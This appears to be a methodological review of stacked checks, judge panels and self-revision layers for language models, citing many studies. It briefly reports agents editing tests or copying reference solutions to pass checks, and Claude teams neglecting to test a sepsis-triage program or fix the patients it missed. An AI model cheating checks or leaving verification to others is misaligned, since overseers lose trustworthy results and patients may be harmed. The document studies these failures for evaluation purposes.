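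Repeated selection may also favour outputs that cheat the check. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) looked for this in agents that generated several candidate actions at each turn and let a second model choose one. Of 2,300 passing attempts, 17 involved cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution, and selection did not significantly increase cheating. This is reassuring about deliberate shortcuts, but the count excludes honest mistakes that the tests fail to catch.

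### How much real checks overlap

The best evidence on overlap comes from panels of language-model judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation φ, it is:

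n/(1 + (n−1)φ)

This gives 2.18 for Kohli's panel. The first five judges account for 1.96 of that, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Kohli's panel of nine judges voted, but the items on which all nine agreed resemble a series of checks, where every check must accept. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of these, meaning that they agreed with most of 100 human annotators. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been right on 99.99%. Unanimity was still useful, since the best single judge was right on 71.8% of all items, but it left two-thirds of the items undecided. The sample deliberately included many items that divided the humans, but Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains less than a seventh of the shortfall on this set.

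Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that dependence was stronger among accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. Using a different kind of judge may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a separate class of judging model.

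A model that checks its own work is also less likely to correct an error than if the same error came from a user. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared as their own, a gap Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it.

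The 64.5% figure compares two success rates, mostly on errors that Tsui planted. It is not the share of a model's own errors that survive its own checking, as Han reports. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Showing a model its draft as if another author had written it is therefore an easy improvement, but most of the model's real mistakes would probably still get through. The 14 models were not reasoning models, which learn from training data full of self-corrections, so the gap between the two rates may be smaller in current systems.

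A stronger checker can catch more errors but may also reject correct answers. On hard mathematics problems, Rajput and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. In their design, rejected answers go to an expensive model, so the extra rejections used up much of the saving from starting with a cheap one.

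They also simulated adding checkers with independent blind spots. Four checkers together accepted 40% of wrong answers, down from 76% with one, and the share of wrong answers in the system's final output fell from 25% to 14%. The simulation assumed an independence that real judges mostly lack, so it shows how much such checkers would help if a developer could find them.

### Agents that leave checking to each other

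The calculations so far treat a check's miss rate as fixed, but an agent may check less carefully when other agents are present. Suppose one checker working alone misses 10% of faults, and two checkers in series each miss 35% because each relies on the other. Even if they err independently, about 12% of faults get past both.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour of this kind in teams of Claude models. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept costs under a limit. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis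 cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less with two other models.

With Mythos Preview, the teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them, so the 84% does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of a smaller gap, and that result was not statistically significant.

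Adding review stages did not reliably help. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone. In all three, coders could not finish a piece of work until the reviewer approved it. Even reviewers told to consider the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change anyone's code, worked much better. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points, or 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for the team. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy on both tasks.

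### When another stage pays

Another check is worth adding if the harm it prevents by rejecting wrong outputs outweighs the harm it does by rejecting correct ones. A developer can measure this only on outputs that have passed all the existing checks. Suppose 1,000 outputs have passed three checks and 20 of them are wrong. A fourth check that rejects eight of the wrong outputs and 15 of the correct ones is worth adding if releasing a wrong output does at least 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. The same check might catch 90% of errors in a general test and still miss most of these 20, because the earlier checks have removed the errors that are easy to catch.

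The new check therefore has to reject wrong answers that the earlier ones accept. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two graders, a strict program that compares formulas and a small language model, on 400 answers to mathematics problems. The language model accepted every answer that the program accepted, plus 59 that the program rejected. Adding the language model after the program would therefore have changed nothing on these answers, while adding the program after the language model would have removed those 59, including some correct ones in unusual forms.

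Judging by the panels, a model from another company is less independent than developers might expect. A check that uses different evidence is probably a better choice. It could run the code, look up a figure in a database, apply static analysis, or screen the user's request as well as the response. Such checks can also make errors. The database in Polat and colleagues' chemistry layer marked correct band gaps as wrong, but another language model would be unlikely to make the same mistakes.

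A developer can easily estimate overlap before building anything by collecting wrong answers from the model the system will use, running the old check and the candidate on each, and counting how often both accept. Suppose each check accepts 30% of the wrong answers. If both accept about 9%, they err nearly independently, and the candidate will catch most of the wrong answers the old check misses. If the overlap is close to 30%, they miss nearly the same answers, and the candidate will add cost and false rejections but catch almost nothing new.

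## Measuring the net effect by category

A repair layer can fix many trivial errors while adding a few serious ones, and its overall recovery and harm rates can hide this. To detect it, a developer has to count the errors removed and added for each kind of error.

### Comparing the same outputs before and after

The developer first saves every output just before and just after the layer, including the outputs that the layer doesn't change. Running the model separately with and without the layer is a poor substitute because language models often answer differently each time, and those differences would get mixed up with the layer's effect.

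People then label the errors in both versions without knowing which one was repaired, because labellers, like users, may check less carefully if they know that software has corrected a text. The developer should put the versions in random order and remove anything that identifies the repaired one, such as tracked changes.

Even careful labellers disagree. In *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2014), two native speakers marked the errors in the same 50 student essays, and one marked 2,397 while the other marked 3,331. In a before-and-after comparison, inconsistent labels look like fixes and breaks. If a labeller judges 10,000 unchanged items twice and changes their mind on 2% of them, the layer will appear to have fixed or broken 200 items it never touched. Labelling unchanged text once and using that label for both versions is safer.

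Having a second person label part of the sample also helps. Hu and colleagues had two people independently label 571 of their 1,250 conversations, then brought in two more reviewers to settle the disagreements. One of the original labellers then labelled the rest using the refined guidance.

Next, the developer assigns each error to a category and counts how many errors the layer removed and added in each. A single repair can remove an error from one category and add one to another. For example, if the layer changes "5 mgg" to "5 g", it removes a spelling error but adds a dosage error, because the dose is now a thousand times too large.

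The developer should choose the counting rule before measuring, because it can change which category looks worst. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) counted regressions in cloud-configuration code, meaning security checks that passed before a repair and failed after it. One check can apply to several parts of a configuration. Access control made up 38.5% of the regressions when a new failure in any part counted, but 9.2% when a check had to go from passing in every part to failing in every part.

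### Error-free inputs

The test set should include inputs with no errors. The layer has nothing to fix in them, so any harmful change is an error it added. *CLFEC* (Kai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of correction systems for professional Chinese writing, includes a set of error-free paragraphs and reports the number of edits per 100 characters, which should be zero. It was above zero for the language models tested. Some edits only swap one good word for another, so labellers still have to decide which ones do harm.

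Published text needs to be checked for errors before it can serve as a control. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on text, mostly from government websites, that had already been through editorial review. On average, each product found about four errors per 10,000 characters, counting only those that human checkers confirmed. At the paragraph length in their test, that is roughly one error in every five paragraphs.

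The test set contains about 49 errors per 10,000 characters, 12 times as many as the published text, because errors were inserted deliberately. This is useful for measuring the recovery rate, but it makes the net effect look better than it would be on real text. Suppose a layer fixes 60% of errors and damages 0.1% of correct characters. In 10,000 characters of the test text, it fixes 29 errors and adds 10. In 10,000 characters of the published text, it fixes two or three and still adds 10. A developer who tests on error-rich material should therefore measure both rates there, then calculate the net effect using the error frequency of the real text.

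### A table by category

The numbers below are invented. They describe a layer that corrects clinical notes.

| Category (invented data) | Errors removed | Errors added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 400 | 60 | +340 |
| Dosage | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| Total | 410 | 85 | +325 |

The layer removes almost five times as many errors as it adds. But if one dosage error does as much harm as w spelling errors, the weighted net effect is 340 − 15w, which is negative when w is above 22.7. Most people would probably rather have 23 misspellings in their notes than one wrong dose, and by that weighting the layer does more harm than good.

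Unlike the total, the table also shows where to restrict the layer. If the developer stops the layer from editing numbers and units, the notes keep 10 dosage errors that it would have fixed but avoid 25 that it would have added.

### Who sets the weights

In published work, researchers usually set the weights, often for technical reasons. Felice and Briscoe (2015), in *Towards a standard evaluation method for grammatical error detection and correction*, give corrections, right or wrong, twice the weight of words left alone. They chose two because larger weights push all the scores toward the ends of the scale. Agyekum and Santos leave weighting by severity to future work.

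A scoring program can also give no weight to a kind of error. The scorer in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) ignores capitalization and punctuation. That is reasonable for a competition about making old newspapers searchable, but a repair layer could remove every comma without lowering its score.

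For a deployed layer, the weights should come from people who understand the consequences of the errors and will have to deal with them. For dosage errors, these are clinicians and pharmacists. The developer is a poor choice because it has an interest in making the layer look good.

Reporting results without weights is often better. The developer can publish the whole table and add the break-even weight, here "net harm if a dosage error counts for more than 23 spelling errors", so that readers can compare it with their own view. If the layer removes more errors than it adds in every category, the weights between categories don't affect the verdict. Another option is to set a ceiling, as Hu and colleagues do. They limit how often users may see a harmful response and, among the systems that stay under that limit, prefer the one that gives the most useful responses. The limit is still a value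 judgement, but people may find it easier to agree on than how much one harm should count against another.

### Testing whether the difference is real

The before and after labels belong to the same items, so the appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only the items whose labels changed. If the layer had no net effect, each changed item would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each changed item, would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

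When Llama-3.1-70B revised its answers to the BoolQ questions, it fixed 122 and broke 159. McNemar's paired test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If we treated the two accuracies as results from separate sets of 3,270 questions, the p-value would be about 0.15, and we might dismiss the loss as noise. The paired test is more sensitive because it excludes the 2,989 questions with the same result both times.

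The test is weak when few items change. Two fixes and five breaks give a p-value of 0.45. With fewer than six changed items, the result cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if all the changes go in the same direction. Serious errors are often rare, so their categories will often show no significant change whatever the layer does.

Testing many categories at once creates the opposite problem, because one of them may look significant by chance. Agyekum and Santos use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For six categories, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0083. The dosage result in the invented table has a p-value of 0.017, so it would be significant as a single test but not as one of six. A developer who had named dosage errors as the main concern before seeing the data could fairly treat it as a single test.

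A confidence interval for each category is more informative than a p-value. For the invented dosage errors, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 27 extra errors, so the break-even weight, estimated at about 23 spelling errors, could be anywhere from 13 to 100.

That interval assumes errors occur independently, but one bad rewrite can add five errors to the same note. Fonseca Cacho avoids the assumption with a paired bootstrap, which treats whole passages as the units. A program draws passages at random, with repeats allowed, until it has a new sample of the original size. It computes the difference between the two versions on that sample, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results.

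### Rare harms and findings of no difference

If a harm has a true rate of x, the chance of seeing none in a sample of n independent items is (1−x)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for x gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Reviewers found no harmful output among the 117 rewrites in Hu and colleagues' moderation test, but by this rule the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. At that rate, a service that makes 100,000 rewrites a day would release 2,500 harmful ones daily. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, a developer would have to check about 3,000 rewrites and find no harmful ones. The rule also assumes that the sample resembles the material the layer will process in use.

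In the same test, 30 conversations ended with a harmful response when the system blocked flagged responses, and the same 30 did when it rewrote them. The p-value is 1, but Hu and colleagues point out that failing to find a difference doesn't show that two systems are equivalent. To show equivalence, a developer has to state in advance how large a difference would be acceptable and then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit.

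Rewriting created no new harmful responses in 1,250 conversations. The rule of three gives a rough upper limit from that result, which is that rewriting probably adds fewer than 0.24 harmful responses per 100 similar conversations. That would meet a limit of 0.5 per 100, had one been set beforehand, but not a limit of 0.1.

### Measures that hide damage

Some studies of repeated repair report the best score reached so far, which can't fall by construction. Agyekum and Santos found this practice throughout earlier work on infrastructure code. In their own data, the raw pass rate fell from 83.4% to 82.6% in the last round. Code that passes every check leaves the loop, so part of that drop may have occurred only because harder cases remained. A best-so-far score is fair if the deployed system keeps its best version and can identify it without an answer key.

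Averages over mixed categories hide damage, as the invented table shows. The same happens when a test mixes clean and faulty inputs, because large gains on the faulty inputs can offset small, steady losses on the clean ones.

Scoring only the items the layer changed leaves out the errors it missed. In the moderation test, the rewrites alone would have scored perfectly, but the 30 harmful responses reached users because the filter never flagged them. Scoring only the responses users saw is also misleading, since a system can lower the harmful share by blocking more. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by all incoming messages. Zhang similarly keeps revised outputs that contain no readable answer and counts them as wrong. Dropping them would hide the cases where revision destroyed a good answer.

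Using the layer's own detector as the judge is even worse. In the moderation test, the number of harmful responses fell from 46 to 30 by the human labels but to zero by the filter's count, because every response that users saw had passed the filter. A different language model may not be a much better judge, because these models often make the same mistakes.

### Measures that expose it

Researchers in grammar correction have long worried about unnecessary edits. Their usual score combines precision (P), the share of a system's edits that are right, with recall (R), the share of errors that it fixes:

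F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

F0.5 counts precision as twice as important as recall. If a sentence has three errors and a system makes a single edit, which is correct, precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F0.5 is 0.71. The older F1 score, which weights the two equally, would be 0.5. Ng and colleagues switched from F1 to F0.5 for their 2014 competition because they thought a wrong correction was worse than a missed one. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) still uses F0.5 for a similar reason. Kai and colleagues went back to F1 because they considered precision and recall equally important in their setting.

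F0.5 penalises wrong edits, but it doesn't show whether the text improved. Felice and Briscoe give an example with ten words, four of them wrong. One system fixes one word and breaks another, and scores 0.42. A second system fixes all four but breaks the six correct words, leaving six errors instead of four, and scores 0.45. A system that does nothing and a system that makes only wrong edits both score zero.

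The I-measure, an alternative to F0.5, compares the edited text with the original. It is 1 for a perfect result, 0 for no change and negative if the text got worse. Of 12 systems from the 2014 competition, only one scored better than leaving the text unchanged. That system made just 26 edits, 19 of them right, in text with nearly 700 errors, and it ranked near the bottom by F0.5. The system with the highest F0.5 made 290 right edits and 337 wrong ones.

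Those results probably overstate the damage. An edit counts as wrong if it matches none of the reference corrections, and no set of references covers every good way to correct a sentence. The teams also probably tuned their systems for F0.5, the competition's official score. In *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics*, Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues had people rank the systems' outputs and found that neither the competition's scorer nor the I-measure matched the human rankings well. The I-measure is useful as a warning that a system may be adding errors, but it is a poor guide to which system people would prefer.

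Reporting precision and recall separately is more informative than combining them into one score. *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reports that changing one generation setting raised precision by up to 11.75 points, while the combined score, F0.5, changed far less. The rule that fixes divided by breaks must exceed the weight w also sets a minimum precision. If every wrong edit breaks something correct, precision must be above w/(1+w), which is 50% for equal weights, 67% when a break counts double, and 96% when it counts 23 times as much.

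Another useful score, used by Ehrmann and colleagues, gives each passage +1 if correction lowers its error rate, −1 if correction raises it and 0 if the rate doesn't change, then takes the average. This prevents a few large improvements from outweighing many small losses, but the score can be positive even when the total number of errors rises. If eight passages each have one fewer error after correction and two each have 10 more, the score is +0.6 and the text has 12 more errors. In their competition, one system scored +0.595 on French texts although the overall error rate rose from 1.76% to 1.85%. Developers should report both this score and the overall error rate, along with how many passages improved and how many got worse, since +0.6 could also mean that six passages in ten improved and none got worse.

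### Three baselines

A repair layer that edits selectively should be compared with doing nothing and with repairing everything. The error rate without any repair shows how much room there was to improve. On the cleanest pages in the OCR competition, only 0.40% of characters were wrong before correction, so a low error rate afterward is weak evidence that the corrector helped.

Zhang shows why both comparisons are necessary. In the selective version, a small classifier decides which answers to revise. Corr2Cause is a test of whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

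| Accuracy | No revision | Always revise | Selective revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, selective revision scores 13.7 points higher than revising every answer, but only 5.2 points higher than never revising. For Llama-3.1-8B, it scores 26 points higher than never revising, but the classifier adds only 0.6 of those points, and revising every answer would provide the rest. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, selective revision looks harmless compared with never revising, but it misses the gain of nearly 28 points from revising every answer.

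The figures for selective revision may be too high, because Zhang could not confirm for every model that the questions used to test the classifier were separate from those used to build it. A developer should tune the selection rule on one set of items and compare all three options on another.

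## Experiments on models revising their own answers

In the simplest repair layer, a model reviews its own answer with no new information. Zhang tested this on 29 open models and three benchmarks: BoolQ (reading), GSM8K (maths) and Corr2Cause (causal inference). A few combinations are missing, leaving 82 model-benchmark pairs.

| | Models that gained | Unchanged | Models that lost | Median change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
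|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 8 | 0 | 20 | −0.6 points | +1.7 | −60.9 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 2 | 10 | +0.1 | +25.5 | −12.1 |
| Corr2Cause | 14 | 3 | 9 | +0.1 | +27.6 | −41.2 |

Most of the changes are small. Of the 20 losses on BoolQ, 12 are under one point.

Some of the extreme results probably have little to do with the models' judgement. Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, where random guessing would score about 50%. It may have stopped giving readable answers, which count as wrong, or reversed most of its answers. On Corr2Cause, three models started at exactly 84.77%, presumably because they answered "no" to every question. The largest gain on Corr2Cause, from 56.1% to 83.7%, may therefore partly reflect a shift toward "no".

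The first answers in Zhang's GSM8K experiment were also surprisingly inaccurate. Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.4% before revision, whereas *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.6% with a plain prompt. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures are 40.9% and 91.1%. If Llama-3.1-8B had started at 81.6% with the recovery and harm rates that Zhang measured, revision would have lowered its accuracy by about nine points instead of raising it by 25.

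The counts in the table are only a rough guide to how often revision hurts. Zhang says the results come from recovered summaries of earlier runs, which used different prompts and settings for different models, and only two of the 82 results could be checked question by question. In one, Olmo-3-7B's accuracy didn't change because no answer changed. The model chose to keep 869 answers and the software kept another 432 by default. In the other, Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 answers and broke 31, but about half of its first attempts hit a length limit before the model finished reasoning. A separate set of plots shows Llama-3.1-70B falling from about 35% to 8% on GSM8K, while the main results show a slight rise, and Zhang could not establish how the two are related.

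### Prompts that invite a change

Zhang also gave 11 models five revision prompts on BoolQ, starting from the same first answers each time. A neutral prompt asked the model to double-check and to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two prompts pushed the model to keep its answer, and two pushed it to switch if its reasoning had any plausible weakness. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least. The more forceful prompts to switch added more breaks than fixes, as one would expect when over 80% of the first answers are right. The prompts to keep the answer unexpectedly did worse than the neutral one, but the five averages have no error margins, so this may be noise.

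*Reflection or Re-Generation?* has clearer evidence that the prompt's wording causes some of the harm. Its prompt presented the first answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. Five models used this prompt to revise their guesses of the 1-to-10 ratings that accompanied film reviews. All five models' guesses got worse, with squared error rising by 5% to 29%. A different prompt, which asked for a revision only if the model could identify a specific error, led to far fewer revisions and less harm, but it did not eliminate the harm.

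The same experiment compared revising with answering again without seeing the first answer. On multiple-choice maths, revision was no better than a fresh answer for any of the five models, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was worse. The paper concludes that revision never significantly beat a fresh answer, but its results contain one exception. On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% with a fresh answer.

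*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that Mao and colleagues found that AI agents on six kinds of task damaged work already verified as correct when told it was faulty. This may be because assistants tend to accept the premise of a request. If so, "find and fix the mistakes" is a bad instruction for a layer that processes mostly correct answers.

### Choosing which answers to revise

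A gate could avoid some of this harm by sending only doubtful answers for revision. Zhang trained small classifiers as gates, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the requested format. The gate beat both never revising and always revising for 19 of the 25 models with a result on BoolQ, but for only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause.

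The gates were better at letting fixes through than at stopping breaks. For Olmo-3.1-32B on BoolQ, revising everything fixed 96 answers and broke 40, while the gate kept 81 of the fixes and still let through 17 of the breaks. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it kept 369 of 381 fixes and let through 24 of 44 breaks. (This assumes that the gated and ungated counts come from the same runs, which the totals suggest but Zhang could not confirm.)

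Zhang then used a selection procedure to pick one of three policies for each model and benchmark: never revise, always revise, or use the gate. It picked the gate 24 times out of 28 on BoolQ, and always revising was a common choice on the other two benchmarks. The chosen policy did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases, compared with 39 for always revising. However, the tuning and test questions may overlap, which could make the procedure look better than it is.

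### A study that found gains

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) reported more favourable results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They tested five mostly newer models on SAT logic puzzles (finding true/false values that satisfy every clause of a formula), two sets of harder questions, and three word games. Averaged over the models, revision raised scores significantly on every benchmark.

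Stav and colleagues report that revision broke at most 2.1% of answers on SAT and up to 13.25% on the harder sets. These percentages are shares of all questions, so the harm rates can be far higher. In the table below, BBEH is Big-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

| | Before | After | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
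|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

When revising its answers on HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three-quarters of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because so few had been correct to begin with. This looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. On SAT, the same model kept all its correct answers. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check, and the revision prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one.

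The gains on BBEH are harder to interpret because the first prompt asked for a single letter or a short answer, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step. Stav and colleagues made sure that the revision prompt contained no extra information about the task, but room to reason can raise accuracy by itself. They found larger gains on the BBEH tasks that need more reasoning, such as logic-grid puzzles (+16 points), and small losses on tasks like film recommendation (−4). This fits their view that revision helps when a model can rework its reasoning, but we would see the same pattern if the revision prompt had merely allowed the models to reason for the first time.

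HLE is a fairer test in this respect because its first prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning. All five models gained 1.2 to 7 points on it, and the gain was statistically significant for two.

Even in this study, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse on the BBEH multiple-choice questions after reviewing their answers. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 98.7% of its own clues when asked to review them, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

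### What could explain the difference

The two studies have no model or benchmark in common, so nobody can say for certain why their results differ.

Initial accuracy may help explain the BoolQ results, since models started at 78% to 91%, but it can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 3 Pro started at 97% on SAT and reached 100%. Of the 18 models in Zhang's study that started below 50% on GSM8K, only two gained more than one point and nine lost accuracy.

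Whether the model can check its answer probably matters more. Claude Haiku 4.5's harm rate ranged from 0% to 77% depending on the task, and it was 0% on the task whose answers were easiest to check. A yes/no question about a passage has no comparable check, because a model that misread the passage the first time may misread it again.

The prompts also affected the results, in opposite directions. Stav and colleagues' revision prompts gave models room to work that they hadn't previously had on BBEH. Zhang's verifier prompt for arithmetic told the model to keep its answer unless it could name a concrete error, and to output only its decision. That would explain why so many of the weak GSM8K scores hardly changed.

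The models in Stav and colleagues' study are also newer and mostly larger, but neither study isolates the effect of model age or size. Part of the disagreement comes only from how the studies summarise their results. Zhang counts how many models lost accuracy, while Stav and colleagues pool results across models. Pooled the same way, Zhang's GSM8K results show an average gain of one point, nearly all of it from Llama-3.1-8B.

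### Do stronger models correct fewer of their own errors?

Li claims that more accurate models correct a smaller share of their own errors, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. On 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, DeepSeek's chat model was right 94% of the time and corrected 17% of its errors in one revision. GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and corrected 27% of its errors, while Claude 3 Haiku was right 70% of the time and corrected 29%.

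This is weak evidence, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five. Three more corrections would have put it level with GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other rates.

The results over three rounds of revision support the claim better. DeepSeek corrected six of its 30 errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 114 of 168 and Claude 3 Haiku 90 of 148, a gap so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

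Li's explanation is the error depth hypothesis. The "deeper" errors of stronger models are misreadings and bad reasoning, while weaker models mostly slip up in arithmetic. There are several problems with the evidence for this:

- The models classified their own errors, and Li had no people check the labels.
- The reported split for DeepSeek is 44% misreadings, 33% faulty logic and 22% arithmetic. No whole number out of 30 gives 44%. The figures fit four, three and two errors out of nine, so most of the 30 were probably never classified.
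- Claude 3 Haiku doesn't fit the pattern. By its own labels, 63% of its errors were deep, compared with 38% for GPT-3.5, yet it corrected a slightly larger share of them in one revision.

A simpler possibility is that a strong model gets only the hardest problems wrong, plus a few where the answer key is mistaken and no revision could succeed. Distinguishing this from a difference in the kind of error would require comparing the models on problems they all got wrong.

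Stav and colleagues' counts give mixed support for the paradox. Stronger models may correct a smaller share of their errors on some tasks, but this isn't a general rule. On SAT, the weakest model, Mistral Large, fixed half of its errors and the strongest, Gemini 3 Pro, fixed all of them, the reverse of what Li found. But on the BBEH questions without answer options, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest recovery rate of the five models, at 9%.

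Li also tried giving each model a hint about where its error was, based on the model's own guess. The hints roughly halved the correction rate for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. The paper reports that they hurt every model, but in its results DeepSeek corrected eight errors with the hints and five without.

### Open answers and multiple choice

The effect of revision may also depend on whether a model chooses from given answers or writes its own. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions with and without answer options, and had them revise their answers for five rounds. The questions came from TinyTruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions, and DisambiguationQA, which concerns ambiguous pronouns.

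One question asks which church all Mexicans belong to, and the correct answer is that there is no such church. Without answer options to choose from, Llama-3.1-8B first answered the Roman Catholic Church, then withdrew that answer in the next round. With options, it moved from one wrong choice to another and reached the right one only in the fifth round.

Rahmani and colleagues see a general pattern in which open answers improve quickly in the first round or two and then drift into new errors, while multiple-choice answers are more stable but tend to stay wrong if they start wrong. The average of their scores over all six models and three prompt styles does not match this pattern.

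| Average accuracy | First answer | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyTruthfulQA, open | 73.5% | 71.3% | 71.7% |
| TinyTruthfulQA, multiple choice | 57.0% | 59.5% | 61.1% |
| DisambiguationQA, open | 21.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| DisambiguationQA, multiple choice | 36.3% | 35.7% | 36.1% |

On TinyTruthfulQA, open answers got worse in the first round of revision and recovered very little afterwards, while multiple-choice answers kept improving.

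Format may not have caused even this difference. On both sets of questions, accuracy rose for the format that started lower and fell for the one that started higher, as the break-even formula would predict if the recovery and harm rates were similar. The changes on DisambiguationQA are also too small to mean much, since each set has only about 100 questions, and none of the models was large and recent.

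### Different methods of revision

Tie and colleagues compared correction methods on roughly 100 questions from each of seven benchmarks. Results varied greatly by method. Reflexion, which was designed to use outside feedback, lowered average accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of six benchmarks when it ran without tools. With tools, it raised accuracy on all six.

Much of the gain on easier problems was available without any revision. On GSM8K, a plain prompt scored 86.5% on average. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that test its own draft, scored 92.2%, and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 92.0%.

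The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. These questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The lower starting score suggests that many first answers were unreadable or incomplete, so revision may have fixed formatting problems as much as scientific errors.

Tie and colleagues also measured recovery and harm rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three benchmarks. Overall, Chain-of-Verification corrected 41% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. They describe this as a good result, but whether it is depends on the benchmark. On HotpotQA, a test of general knowledge, the rates were 52% and 6.7%, so the method breaks even when initial accuracy is 88.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 88.3%, so revising every answer would have gained it almost nothing. On GPQA, where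 it started at 32%, the same calculation gives a gain of about 19 points.

Another way to limit the damage is to revise several drafts and take a vote, so that one bad revision doesn't decide the answer. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had small open models write eight solutions to each maths problem, put each solution through four rounds of criticism and revision, and choose the most common final answer. This beat a vote among eight unrevised solutions in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 29.4% to 58.0% on a set of competition problems.

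However, the method makes 13 times as many calls to the model, and the criticism step contributed little. Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 55.6% when Bilal and colleagues left it out. Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving a small model more chances to work through the problem, not from the model finding its own mistakes.

### Newer reasoning models

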